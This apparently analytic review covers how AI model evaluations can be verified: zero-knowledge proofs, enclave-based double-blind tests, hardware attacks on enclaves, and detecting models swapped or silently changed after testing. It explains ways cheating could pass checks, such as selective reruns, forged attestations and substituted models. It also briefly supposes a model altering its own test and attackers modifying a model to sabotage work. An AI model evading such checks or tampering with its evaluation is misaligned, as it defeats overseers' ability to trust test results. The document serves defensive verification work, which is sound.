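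*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's fairness before release, without real customers. It combines a commitment to the model, a joint coin toss and a zero-knowledge proof, so neither side can manipulate the test data. In a typical coin toss, one side commits to a random number, the other announces its own, and the sum determines the outcome. For 10,000 cases with ten features each and a model of 100 small decision trees, the proof took 42 seconds to make and 2 seconds to check. If the cases split evenly between two groups, each group has 5,000, more than the 4,060 that Segal and colleagues' cautious formula requires for a margin of 0.05.

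This system is the most convincing of the fairness systems for a lender's test before release, because it addresses the weakness that Luck and colleagues found in certificates based on data the developer already knows. The coin toss can't ensure that the test cases are realistic, though, so the certificate could describe a population that doesn't exist, with combinations of income and debt that no applicant has.

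### Proofs that include the training data

ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can answer questions about what went into a model, such as whether its training data included the audit set. The developer commits to the training data and weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. Anyone can then propose a function of the data and weights, and the developer publishes the result with a proof. A regulator could ask how many of the lender's test cases appear in the training data, or request the comparison by age that the lender left out. The developer can refuse, but others would see the refusal.

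Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that checking for demographic disparity costs $108. They measured this on 1,020 photographs of flowers, which have no demographic groups, so the figure estimates computing costs and provides no evidence about fairness. Proving the training is usually the expensive part. An audit of how a film recommender would have behaved with different inputs required training it twice and cost $8,456. The system also doesn't detect deliberately corrupted training data.

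Proving all of a large language model's training is impractical. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof about one challenge of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens, so a developer could prove only samples of the training.

### The price of a 1,000-prompt safety test

Proving a language model's answers has become far cheaper. *Sable* (2026), published in November, compares recent systems by their proving time per parameter and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). For a model with 32 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens per prompt and answer, 1,000 prompts would take:

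| System | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Time on one machine | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 30.2 | 11 days | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 0.48–0.75 | 4.3–6.7 hours | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 0.56 | 5 hours | Yes |

The 2026 systems reduce the cost of the test to between $13 and $20, assuming the machine costs $3 an hour. Some of the improvement over zkLLM comes from newer graphics processors. FlashProve's figure comes from a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the figure counts only those parameters. Sable's cost was 6 to 11 times higher than FlashProve's on a model of this type.

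A serious safety test would be larger. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 100 attempts at each prompt, FlashProve's rate implies that proving would take 65 days on one machine and cost about $4,700, which a leading developer could easily afford. Proving is still roughly 50 times slower than running the model, and enclaves add much less overhead, but for short answers cost is no longer a good reason to rule out proofs. This conclusion does not extend to agents that work for hours, because FlashProve's rate is for texts of 1,024 tokens, and the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the length.

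### Rounding, chance and graders

Models normally calculate with fractions, but proof systems use whole numbers, so the developer multiplies everything by a scale factor and rounds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that one model scored 59.1% on a standard image test when divisions rounded down and 70.4% when they rounded to the nearest whole number. With enough precision, their image models came within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training. But each doubling of the scale factor nearly doubled the proving time, which rose from 47.5 seconds for one training step at 2¹² to 328 seconds at 2¹⁵.

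The proof is then about a rounded copy of the model. If the lender uses the original to make decisions, some applicants close to the cut-off will get a different result from the one the rounded copy gives, and an honest lender could fail a challenge. South and colleagues allow answers to differ within a set tolerance, but a dishonest lender could also alter answers within that tolerance. It would be safer to use the rounded model for the decisions themselves. The problem is worse for language models, because one different token can change the rest of the answer. Sable addresses this by fixing every rounding step in advance, so that the proof and the computation have to match exactly.

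Chatbots also choose their words partly at random. A developer that controls the random numbers can rerun the model whenever an answer looks bad and prove only the good answers. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, the developer would need about 1,010 runs to collect 1,000 harmless answers, and every proof would be valid. In OATH, the customer and the provider generate the random numbers together, so the provider can't choose them, and the proof covers the model's use of them. An evaluator could prevent selective reruns in the same way for each safety prompt, provided that the developer has committed to the model first.

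Grading adds another calculation that someone has to trust. South and colleagues discuss tests in which a model writes computer code. If the developer publishes the code, readers can run it themselves. They consider it much harder to keep the code secret, because the developer would then have to prove that the model wrote every token in the right order and that the program ran correctly.

The same choice arises when a second language model grades the answers. If the answers are public and the grader is an open model, anyone can rerun the grading. If the answers must stay secret because they contain, say, instructions for making a weapon, the developer has to prove the grader's computation too. This takes a second commitment and about doubles the computation needed, if the grader is the same size and reads texts of the same length. The proof shows only that the grader labeled an answer harmless,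 so people still have to check a sample of its grades.

### Which claims the proofs support

If someone changes a proved score, the proof no longer verifies. The proof doesn't cover the date or the evaluator's name, however, so proving the date still requires a transparency log. AudiFair, FairZK and ZKAudit each produce a cryptographic commitment to the model, but someone has to demand further proofs after release to check whether customers are getting that model.

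| | South and colleagues | FairProof | OATH | FairZK | AudiFair | ZKAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Score only | Certificate only | Result only, for the auditor | Score only | Result only | Result only |
| Time | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Computation | Yes | Yes, for each decision | Yes, with random checks | Yes, but of a loose limit | Yes | Yes |
| Model identity | For challenged answers | For every decision | For nearly all decisions | With later proofs | With later proofs | With later proofs |
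| Generalisation | With fresh cases | No | Measures real past customers | Limit too loose to help | To the population sampled | With fresh cases |
| Validity | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Completeness | Partly, if all answers are public | No | Partly, for logged decisions | No | No | Partly, if the developer accepts requests |

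## Prototypes and pilots of evaluation inside secure hardware

An enclave is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's owner. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, it lets an evaluator test a model without showing the developer the test prompts. The developer sends in its model, the evaluator sends in its prompts, and only the result they agreed to release comes out. Both sides first need evidence of what the enclave is running, which they get through remote attestation, where the chip signs a statement about the software.

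### Remote attestation step by step

The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check the chip's signature. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The machine's owner can shut the enclave down but, if the hardware works as designed, can't read its memory.

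Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an evaluator can check an enclave before trusting it with secret prompts:

1. Measure the software. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The hashes form a chain like that of a simple log, so the last one, m, covers everything from the firmware to the test program.
2. Sign the measurement. The evaluator sends a fresh random number N. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory. The chip then signs the measurement, the new public key and the random number together: σ = Sign(m, pk, N).
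3. Compare it with a known build. The evaluator checks the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that N is the number it sent, and compares m with the value it gets by building the same software from public source code.
4. Release the secrets. Only if everything matches does the evaluator encrypt its prompts with pk and send them. The developer makes the same checks before sending the model's weights.

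Without N, the operator could replay a report made before it changed the software. Without pk, it could show the evaluator a genuine report from one machine and collect the prompts on another.

The third step is often the hardest. Two people who compile the same source code usually get slightly different files, because the tools insert dates and file locations, and any difference changes m completely. A reproducible build removes those differences. One independent person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution, so not every evaluator has to rebuild the software. Only the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, the chip's microcode and security firmware. Evaluators have to trust Intel or AMD for those, though they can refuse outdated versions.

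A matching measurement shows which software started, but that software may still be unsafe. For example, Trask and colleagues note that an enclave with remote login left on would let an administrator change the program after the chip had signed the measurement. This casts doubt on their later speculation that if an advanced model tried to alter its own test, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. That would happen only if something kept measuring the software while it ran.

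In the lender's case, a regulator could send 2,000 fresh applicant records into the enclave and get back only the gap of 0.05. The regulator could then reuse the records, as with secure multiparty computation.

### The Cambridge prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system at the University of Cambridge that continues to work after a model's release. It has three stages:

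1. Preparation, which is optional. The developer loads its model into an enclave, which makes a smaller copy with less precise weights and signs the hashes of both versions.
2. Audit. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the test code and data. The enclave runs the test, releases a single combined result R, and signs a statement that links R to the hashes of the model and the test. It publishes the statement on a transparency log.
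3. Use. Another enclave downloads that statement and refuses to run a model with a different hash. Each customer's answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and R.

A refused applicant who received such a statement could show a regulator that the audited model made the decision.

Releasing only R protects the developer, because test code could otherwise hide pieces of the weights in its output. A percentage with two decimals has 10,001 possible values, so it carries about 13 bits. Even the compressed model in the Cambridge experiments takes up about 32 billion bits.

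The design might also help show whether the log is complete. The enclave publishes a signed notice when it starts, before anyone loads a model. If the log also included these notices, a notice without a matching result would suggest that somebody abandoned a test.

According to the text, the chip signs R together with the hashes, but the published pseudocode mistakenly signs only the hashes and publishes R separately. If a programmer copied the pseudocode exactly, the signature would be valid whatever score was published with it.

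Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, in one of Amazon's enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: exam questions (MMLU), news articles to summarise (XSum) and messages to a chatbot (ToxicChat). They then ran the same tests on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | Graphics processor |
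|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Exam questions correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7 as the ratio of the enclave's cost to a graphics processor's, but this is the ratio for the ordinary four-core processor ($2.61 to the graphics processor's $0.12). By the table's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

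The enclave itself accounts for little of this difference, since it was only 10% slower than an ordinary processor with the same number of cores. The price per token roughly doubled because the team had to rent a machine with eight cores to give four to the enclave. The rest of the difference comes from running without a graphics processor, which Amazon's enclaves could not use.

At these rates, a safety test with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 tokens for each prompt and answer would take 6.3 days in the enclave and cost $58. At FlashProve's 2026 rate, a zero-knowledge proof for a model of this size would take about 75 minutes and cost less than $4. An enclave without a graphics processor is therefore no longer cheaper than a proof.

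Someone who honestly reran the test could also get a score several points away from the signed one. The first three columns show results for the same compressed model, yet its exam scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random word choice, although they list a fixed random seed for each test.

The enclave's model scored 51.4% on all questions, or 57.4% when the team left out replies in the wrong format. The paper gives two scores for the uncompressed model on the graphics processor, 54.6% and 58.9%, without clearly explaining the difference. Comparing 58.9% with 51.4% gives a gap of 7.5 points, but that may be unfair. If 58.9% also leaves out badly formatted replies, the gap is only 3.2 points on all questions and 1.5 points without those replies.

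The size of this gap matters because the preparation stage is meant to let a developer audit the compressed copy and release the full model. The chip's signature shows that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In a separate experiment, versions with 2, 4 and 8 bits per weight gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500. These similar counts are mildly reassuring, but with so few toxic replies, the test could miss a nearly twofold difference between versions.

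ToxicChat was also the only one of the three benchmarks that tested safety directly. Just 1.78% of its messages are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or about nine prompts in 500. The results are therefore very weak evidence about Llama's safety, although the prototype is good evidence that an evaluation can run in an enclave.

### The double-blind pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset, so no real secrets were at risk. Each side also provided a mock version of its material so a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. Both organisations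 then reviewed and signed the code, and an enclave in Microsoft's cloud ran it on an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor to support enclaves.

With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and the steps done by people took the other 96% of the time. The parties could review every action in a shared log.

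*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had taken part in evaluations with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, fast model that Google had already released in 2025, so the pilots tested a method of evaluation and didn't inform a release decision.

Two evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to look for harmful content in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,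 frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

The two sides might also want to hide some of their code from each other, but each normally reads all the code before approving it, in case the other side's program copies secrets out of the enclave. OpenMined's solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list includes operations like adding arrays of numbers and excludes anything that can send data out.

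The setup for Gemini fell short of this plan in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues disclose:

- Some of Google's code was proprietary, and replacing it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that every part used only approved functions. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
- Outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build requires Google's private signing keys. The source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process.
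- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud operator and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. That is reasonable when the cloud operator has no stake in the test. But in these pilots, Google owned the data centre and was the party that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. It also supplied code that outsiders couldn't fully inspect and ran the service that certified the result. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong here. AVERI still had to trust Google, though less than if it had sent its prompts through Google's ordinary service.

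The attestation doesn't cover the grading of AVERI's test either, because AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff evaluated them. A signed report could show that a certain program ran in the enclave, but not that AVERI graded fairly. Google couldn't check the grades because it wasn't allowed to see the answers. If they had disagreed about the score, they would have needed someone they both trusted to regrade the answers.

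Google DeepMind's announcement, the technical paper and OpenMined's post give no safety score and mention no entry in a public log. OpenMined refers readers to further posts by AVERI and MLCommons. The paper's 30 authors all come from organisations that took part, and half are from Google. Outside readers therefore have only the participants' word that the checks succeeded. Google could have published the attestation report without exposing its weights or anyone's prompts. A score would have been more sensitive, but the Cambridge design provides for publishing both the score and the report.

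Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay these evaluations more than computing does. This is consistent with the 2024 trial, in which the computing took little more than a minute. The finding suggests that standard contracts and test programs would reduce delays more than faster chips would.

Some of this standardisation has begun in medicine. In August 2026 Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of the medical testing platform MedPerf that runs in enclaves (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). It lets hospitals test models on patients' data without showing the data to the developer or the model's code to the hospital. A lender is in a similar position, since its model is secret and its regulator may have confidential data about real people.

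### Larger models

The pilots used one H100 with 80 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, the chip could hold a model with at most 80 billion parameters, and in practice fewer, because the calculations also need memory. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of support for multiple graphics processors as a limitation of enclaves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026) argued that memory and speed constraints made it impractical to run large models entirely inside enclaves.

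This objection is now too sweeping. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reported in June that Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, had run GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in enclaves on eight graphics processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, provided the enclaves and so has an interest in the result, but the test shows that one machine can handle a very large model.

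Besides reading the model's answers, Pour Demain used tools to record the model's activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers while producing an answer. Activations can reveal problems that don't show in the answers. The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4% with these tools attached, compared with 6.7% in ordinary use.

The difference comes from how graphics processors receive instructions. Calculations on the graphics processor run at nearly full speed in an enclave, but the enclave encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor. Normally the software records all the steps needed to produce a token and replays them with a single instruction. The tools have to stop at each layer, so they send hundreds of instructions over the encrypted connection instead of one.

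The tools add more time than the enclave does. In the post's most detailed timings, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tools and 2.168 seconds with the tools in an enclave, nearly five times as long as in ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma think developers could reduce the slowdown by stopping only at the layers they want to inspect.

For a test that looks only at a model's answers, the enclave adds very little overhead. Allen and colleagues cite less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The figure of under 5% in the paper on the Gemini pilots comes from Nvidia's earlier work, not from measurements in the pilots.

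Models that need several machines are still difficult to evaluate inside secure hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers in May, concluded that current enclaves are usually unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Weights of 3 TB would fill at least 38 chips like the one in the Gemini pilots. When a model is spread over many chips, the timing of messages between them might also reveal how it works. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger clusters next.

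### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly used physical attacks to break the protection of enclaves. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists products from Nvidia, AMD and Intel among those affected. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers did this again in September on current Intel and AMD hardware, including the Intel type used in the Gemini pilots.

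Intel (2025) considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, meaning it doesn't promise to prevent them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix. A summary on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, adds that Intel can't repair its memory encryption by updating the chip's microcode, so a full repair would probably take new hardware. AMD has nevertheless repaired another physical weakness that it considers out of scope, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025.

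Other weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. In April, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advised programmers on how to prevent a malicious cloud operator from inferring some of an enclave's data, after research showed this was possible. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported flaws in AMD's enclaves, one of which lets attackers forge attestations.

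Forgery is worse than a leak for anyone relying on an evaluation record, because a developer who could forge an attestation could present a signed score for a test that never ran. These findings also weaken the argument that cheating would require the manufacturer's cooperation, since a cloud operator who controls the machine might be able to cheat without it.

An evaluator would therefore be safer if the enclave were in a data centre that neither side owned. The workshop's participants also discussed enclosures that prevent or record tampering. They doubted that attestation alone would be enough in a data centre controlled by a hostile state. For a lender and its regulator, an independent data centre with ordinary physical security is probably adequate, since the lender would have to break into it to cheat on a test.

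Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which ones to trust. This makes false scores less likely but increases the risk that the model's weights will leak. If each of three types of enclave independently had a 10% chance of being broken, a cheat who had to forge all three attestations would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding, but there would be a 27% chance that at least one enclave could leak the weights.

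A further risk is that someone could record the encrypted upload of a model and read it later. The Cambridge prototype exchanges keys with Curve25519, another elliptic curve of about 256 bits, so this may be possible if Valsorda is right that such curves are probably broken. Nothing can make a recorded upload secret again, although a new timestamp can preserve the value of an old signature. The prototype's designers note that a real system could use post-quantum methods, and a developer should insist on these before sending valuable weights.

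### Trust in a chip and trust in a proof

Both an enclave and a zero-knowledge proof can support the claim of computation, but they rest on different assumptions.

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader has to trust | The chip's design, the manufacturer's protection of its keys, whoever controls the machine, and the software | The underlying mathematics, the equations that represent the model, the checking software and, for some systems, the initial setup |
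| Can the evaluator hide its prompts from the developer? | Yes | No, in current systems |
| Where the weights are | Encrypted on a machine that someone else may control | With the developer |
| Extra computing | About 5–7% for ordinary tests | About 50 times the cost of running the model |
| What can happen if it fails | False scores, and leaks of prompts or weights | False scores, but the weights stay with the developer |

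A cryptographic proof requires less trust than an enclave, because the reader doesn't have to trust the machine that produced it. As long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems, the score is genuine even if the developer generated the proof on its own hardware. With an enclave, the reader relies on a company's engineering and on the honesty of people with physical access to the machine. Published source code and reproducible builds reduce this reliance but can't remove it.

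Enclaves require more trust than proofs, and the main argument for accepting this used to be that they need less computation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026) describes a series of projects that use enclaves to certify a model's performance, fairness or safety, and calls proofs "prohibitive". The proof systems of 2026 are no longer prohibitive for short answers, but enclaves still need much less computation for long tasks and for inspecting a model's internal calculations.

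The better argument for enclaves now is that they can hide the test from the developer. This advantage is modest for a fairness test, because a regulator can usually draw fresh applicants after the lender has committed to its model. But experts may have spent months writing the prompts for a safety test, and some may be dangerous to share. An evaluator with such prompts gains more from an enclave than from a proof, even on hardware with known weaknesses, as long as the developer doesn't control the machine.

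An evaluator could also combine the two. The developer would commit to its weights, and the enclave would run the full secret test with the random choices fixed in advance. The evaluator would pick 30 prompts at random, reveal only those, and ask the developer to prove that the committed model gives the recorded answers. If the developer had secretly run a safer model that answered 10% of the prompts differently, the chance of catching the swap would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. At FlashProve's rate, the 30 proofs would take nine minutes for a model with 32 billion parameters and cost less than 50 cents. The evaluator would have to retire the 30 revealed prompts. The enclave would also have to round its calculations exactly as the proof does, or an honest developer could fail the check.

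## Observations of whether users get the model that was tested

An enclave can be configured to run only the model an evaluator tested. But most people reach AI models through ordinary web services, where they see only a model name and the answers. Researchers who tested such services from outside have found many whose answers differ from those of the model they name.

### What can change after a test

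*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways to alter a deployed model, including further training, lower numerical precision and a new system prompt. Other parts of the system can change too. A hash of the weights would reveal only some of these changes.

| Change | Example | Would a hash of the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights | A host serves an older version | Yes |
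| Further training | The lender retrains on new repayment data | Yes, unless the new weights are in a separate add-on file that the hash leaves out |
| Numerical precision | A host rounds 16-bit weights to 4 bits to save money | Only if the hash covers the rounded copy |
| Settings | The lender raises the cut-off for approval | No |
| System prompt | A company tells its chatbot to be less cautious | No |
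| Tools | A chatbot gains web search | No |
| Safety filters | A host removes a program that blocks harmful requests | No |
| Routing | A service sends easy questions to a cheaper model | No, because the hash can be right for a model that answers only some requests |

A change in numerical precision is the least obvious way for users to get a different model from the one tested. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, made 4-bit versions of two models by choosing an option when loading them, so a hash of the original file would still have matched.

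### Hosted copies of open models

Open models allow the clearest comparison, because researchers can run a reference copy themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this in summer 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models, which nine companies offered through 31 services. They sent each service 20 or 25 prompts, collected about ten answers per prompt, and counted the character positions at which pairs of answers to the same prompt matched:

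Distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If the same model wrote both sets, the distance between them should be close to zero. The test flagged 11 of the 31 services. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would explain fewer than one. Eleven is probably an undercount, because the test typically caught 77% of deliberate alterations in simulations and had less power on the live services. Each audit cost less than $1.

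One company, Perplexity, failed every test. Its version of one Llama model was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different developer. A difference doesn't have to mean worse answers, though. On a coding test, the distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed, but he did this work at Stanford and did not share the results with the company before publication.)

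In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues compared their own copy of Llama 3.1 8B with the versions offered by five services. One matched closely, and another was consistent with the 8-bit precision it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older template for formatting messages, with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. Those two may have been using exactly the weights Meta released.

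### Resellers and safety scores

The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. The study tested eight models from each of three resellers in depth, using a fingerprinting tool that asks set questions and matches the replies to a library of known models.

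In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies looked like they came from a different model. The model that two resellers sold as "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. When the team tried the tool on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of swaps. In the same trial, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest samples and missed 18.7% of swaps.

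Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has no obvious reason to make such a substitution. The tool may have confused closely related models, a weakness that could easily go unnoticed in a trial with only three honest services.

Models also scored differently on safety tests when accessed through resellers, sometimes higher and sometimes lower than on the official service. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to grade answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Against one method of bypassing safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's own service and about 0.67 through each of the three resellers. A researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the risk of the official service. On another test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.05 through one reseller and 0.01 on the official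 service, but with 50 prompts this difference amounts to only two more fully harmful answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% on the official service to about 37% on the resold ones. The test may have been wrong, or the resellers may have run the right model with different settings, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. In either case, a matching fingerprint was poor evidence that an evaluation of the official service also applied to a resold one.

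### Changes under the same name

Official services also change over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of this, including one in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can move that name to a newer version at any time, so its safety score may go out of date without notice.

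Choosing a dated version of a model should prevent silent updates, but may not always do so. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the "only plausible explanation". That seems too strong, because eight exact zeros could also come from a fault, such as replies in a format that the scoring program no longer recognised. The results suggest a silent update, but a customer cannot confirm or rule one out from outside.

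Some changes to deployed models are accidental. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and stopped its models from choosing the most likely next word. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A hash of the weights would not have revealed the bug, because the fault was in how the software picked words. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that, as a result of such changes, the model named in a compliance document may not be the one that customers use.

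Outsiders could detect many such changes cheaply. Some services report the probabilities their models assign to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that comparing these probabilities over time can detect even one step of further training, using prompts and answers of a single token. This method doesn't show whether a change affects safety, but evaluators can use it to decide when to investigate.

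### Recomputing logged answers

Anyone who holds the weights can check individual answers by recomputing them. Simply rerunning the prompt doesn't work, because processors add numbers in different orders and round differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers. Their method tolerates this noise:

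1. The service logs the prompt, the answer and the random seed.
2. The verifier feeds the whole logged answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives a score ℓ to every possible token at each position. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.
3. The verifier uses the seed to recreate the random noise g that the service added to the scores, and finds the token v that should have won.
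4. For the token t in the log, the verifier computes δ = [ℓ(v) + T × g(v)] − [ℓ(t) + T × g(t)], where T is the temperature.
5. The verifier caps extreme values of δ, averages over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest hardware produces.

In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, so δ was usually zero. With the hardest of the three models tested, 300 tokens from a 4-bit copy scored worse than 300 honest tokens more than 99.9% of the time. Small changes in settings were much harder to catch. When the honest runs came from mixed hardware, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens.

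Recomputation is harder to fool than a statistical comparison, because the seed leaves the service almost no choice of tokens. In one experiment, raising or lowering an altered model's temperature was enough to get it past a simpler test that used no seed. But an outsider can't recompute a secret model's answers. Even with an open model, a customer who can't set the seed can check only answers at temperature zero, and a dishonest host could use the right model only for those requests.

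### How many answers to check

Suppose that 1% of a service's answers secretly come from another model, and that a check on any single answer is perfectly reliable. A random check misses the swap 99% of the time, so

Pr[300 checks find at least one swap] = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Raising the chance of detection to 99% takes 459 checks. These numbers are the same whether the service gives a million answers a day or a billion. If only one answer in 1,000 came from the other model, a 95% chance of detecting it would take about 3,000 checks.

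Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so recomputing 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about a dollar. If the weights are secret, the service could supply zero-knowledge proofs of the sampled answers instead.

False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest service has a 95% chance of at least one flag in 300 answers, so a single flag doesn't show that the service swapped models. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the check must wrongly flag no more than about one honest answer in 5,850. A stricter threshold will miss more swaps, but a check that misses a fifth of them still has a 91% chance of finding at least one in 300 answers.

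The service also mustn't know in advance which answers the verifier will choose. It could publish a hash of each day's log before the verifier picks a sample, and customers could compare their own copies with the log to check that it is complete. The sample also has to cover the whole period. If a host switches to a cheaper model on one day in 100, 300 checks on any other day won't detect the switch. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a session on logging inputs and outputs securely for this kind of later sampling.

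### Signed outputs and Anthropic's prototype

A service could sign each answer together with a hash of the model's weights. The signature alone would show only that the service claims those weights produced the answer. Tying the claim to the actual computation takes further evidence, such as recomputation or an enclave's attestation. Tinfoil (2026) sells a service that uses enclave attestation and describes it as a cryptographic guarantee that customers get a specific set of weights.

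*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes an identifier that language models already have. The probabilities a model produces all lie on a high-dimensional ellipse specific to that model, and producing others that fit is practically infeasible without the model's parameters. A match could therefore show that an answer came from someone with access to the model. This evidence is less useful against a dishonest host, which has the parameters and might be able to fit another model's answer to the ellipse.

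In April 2026 Anthropic committed to building a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. Anthropic's *Previous goals* defines this as signing outputs in a way that ties them to a particular set of weights. The company was concerned that sophisticated attackers might break in and modify a model after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the model serve their own goals.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on 19 October that the company had met the goal. The prototype runs on the systems that serve the company's models and checks that outputs come from specific weights. While developing it, Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one harmless and extremely rare fault. The company now calls the project "inference verification", because it thinks methods other than proofs could give enough assurance.

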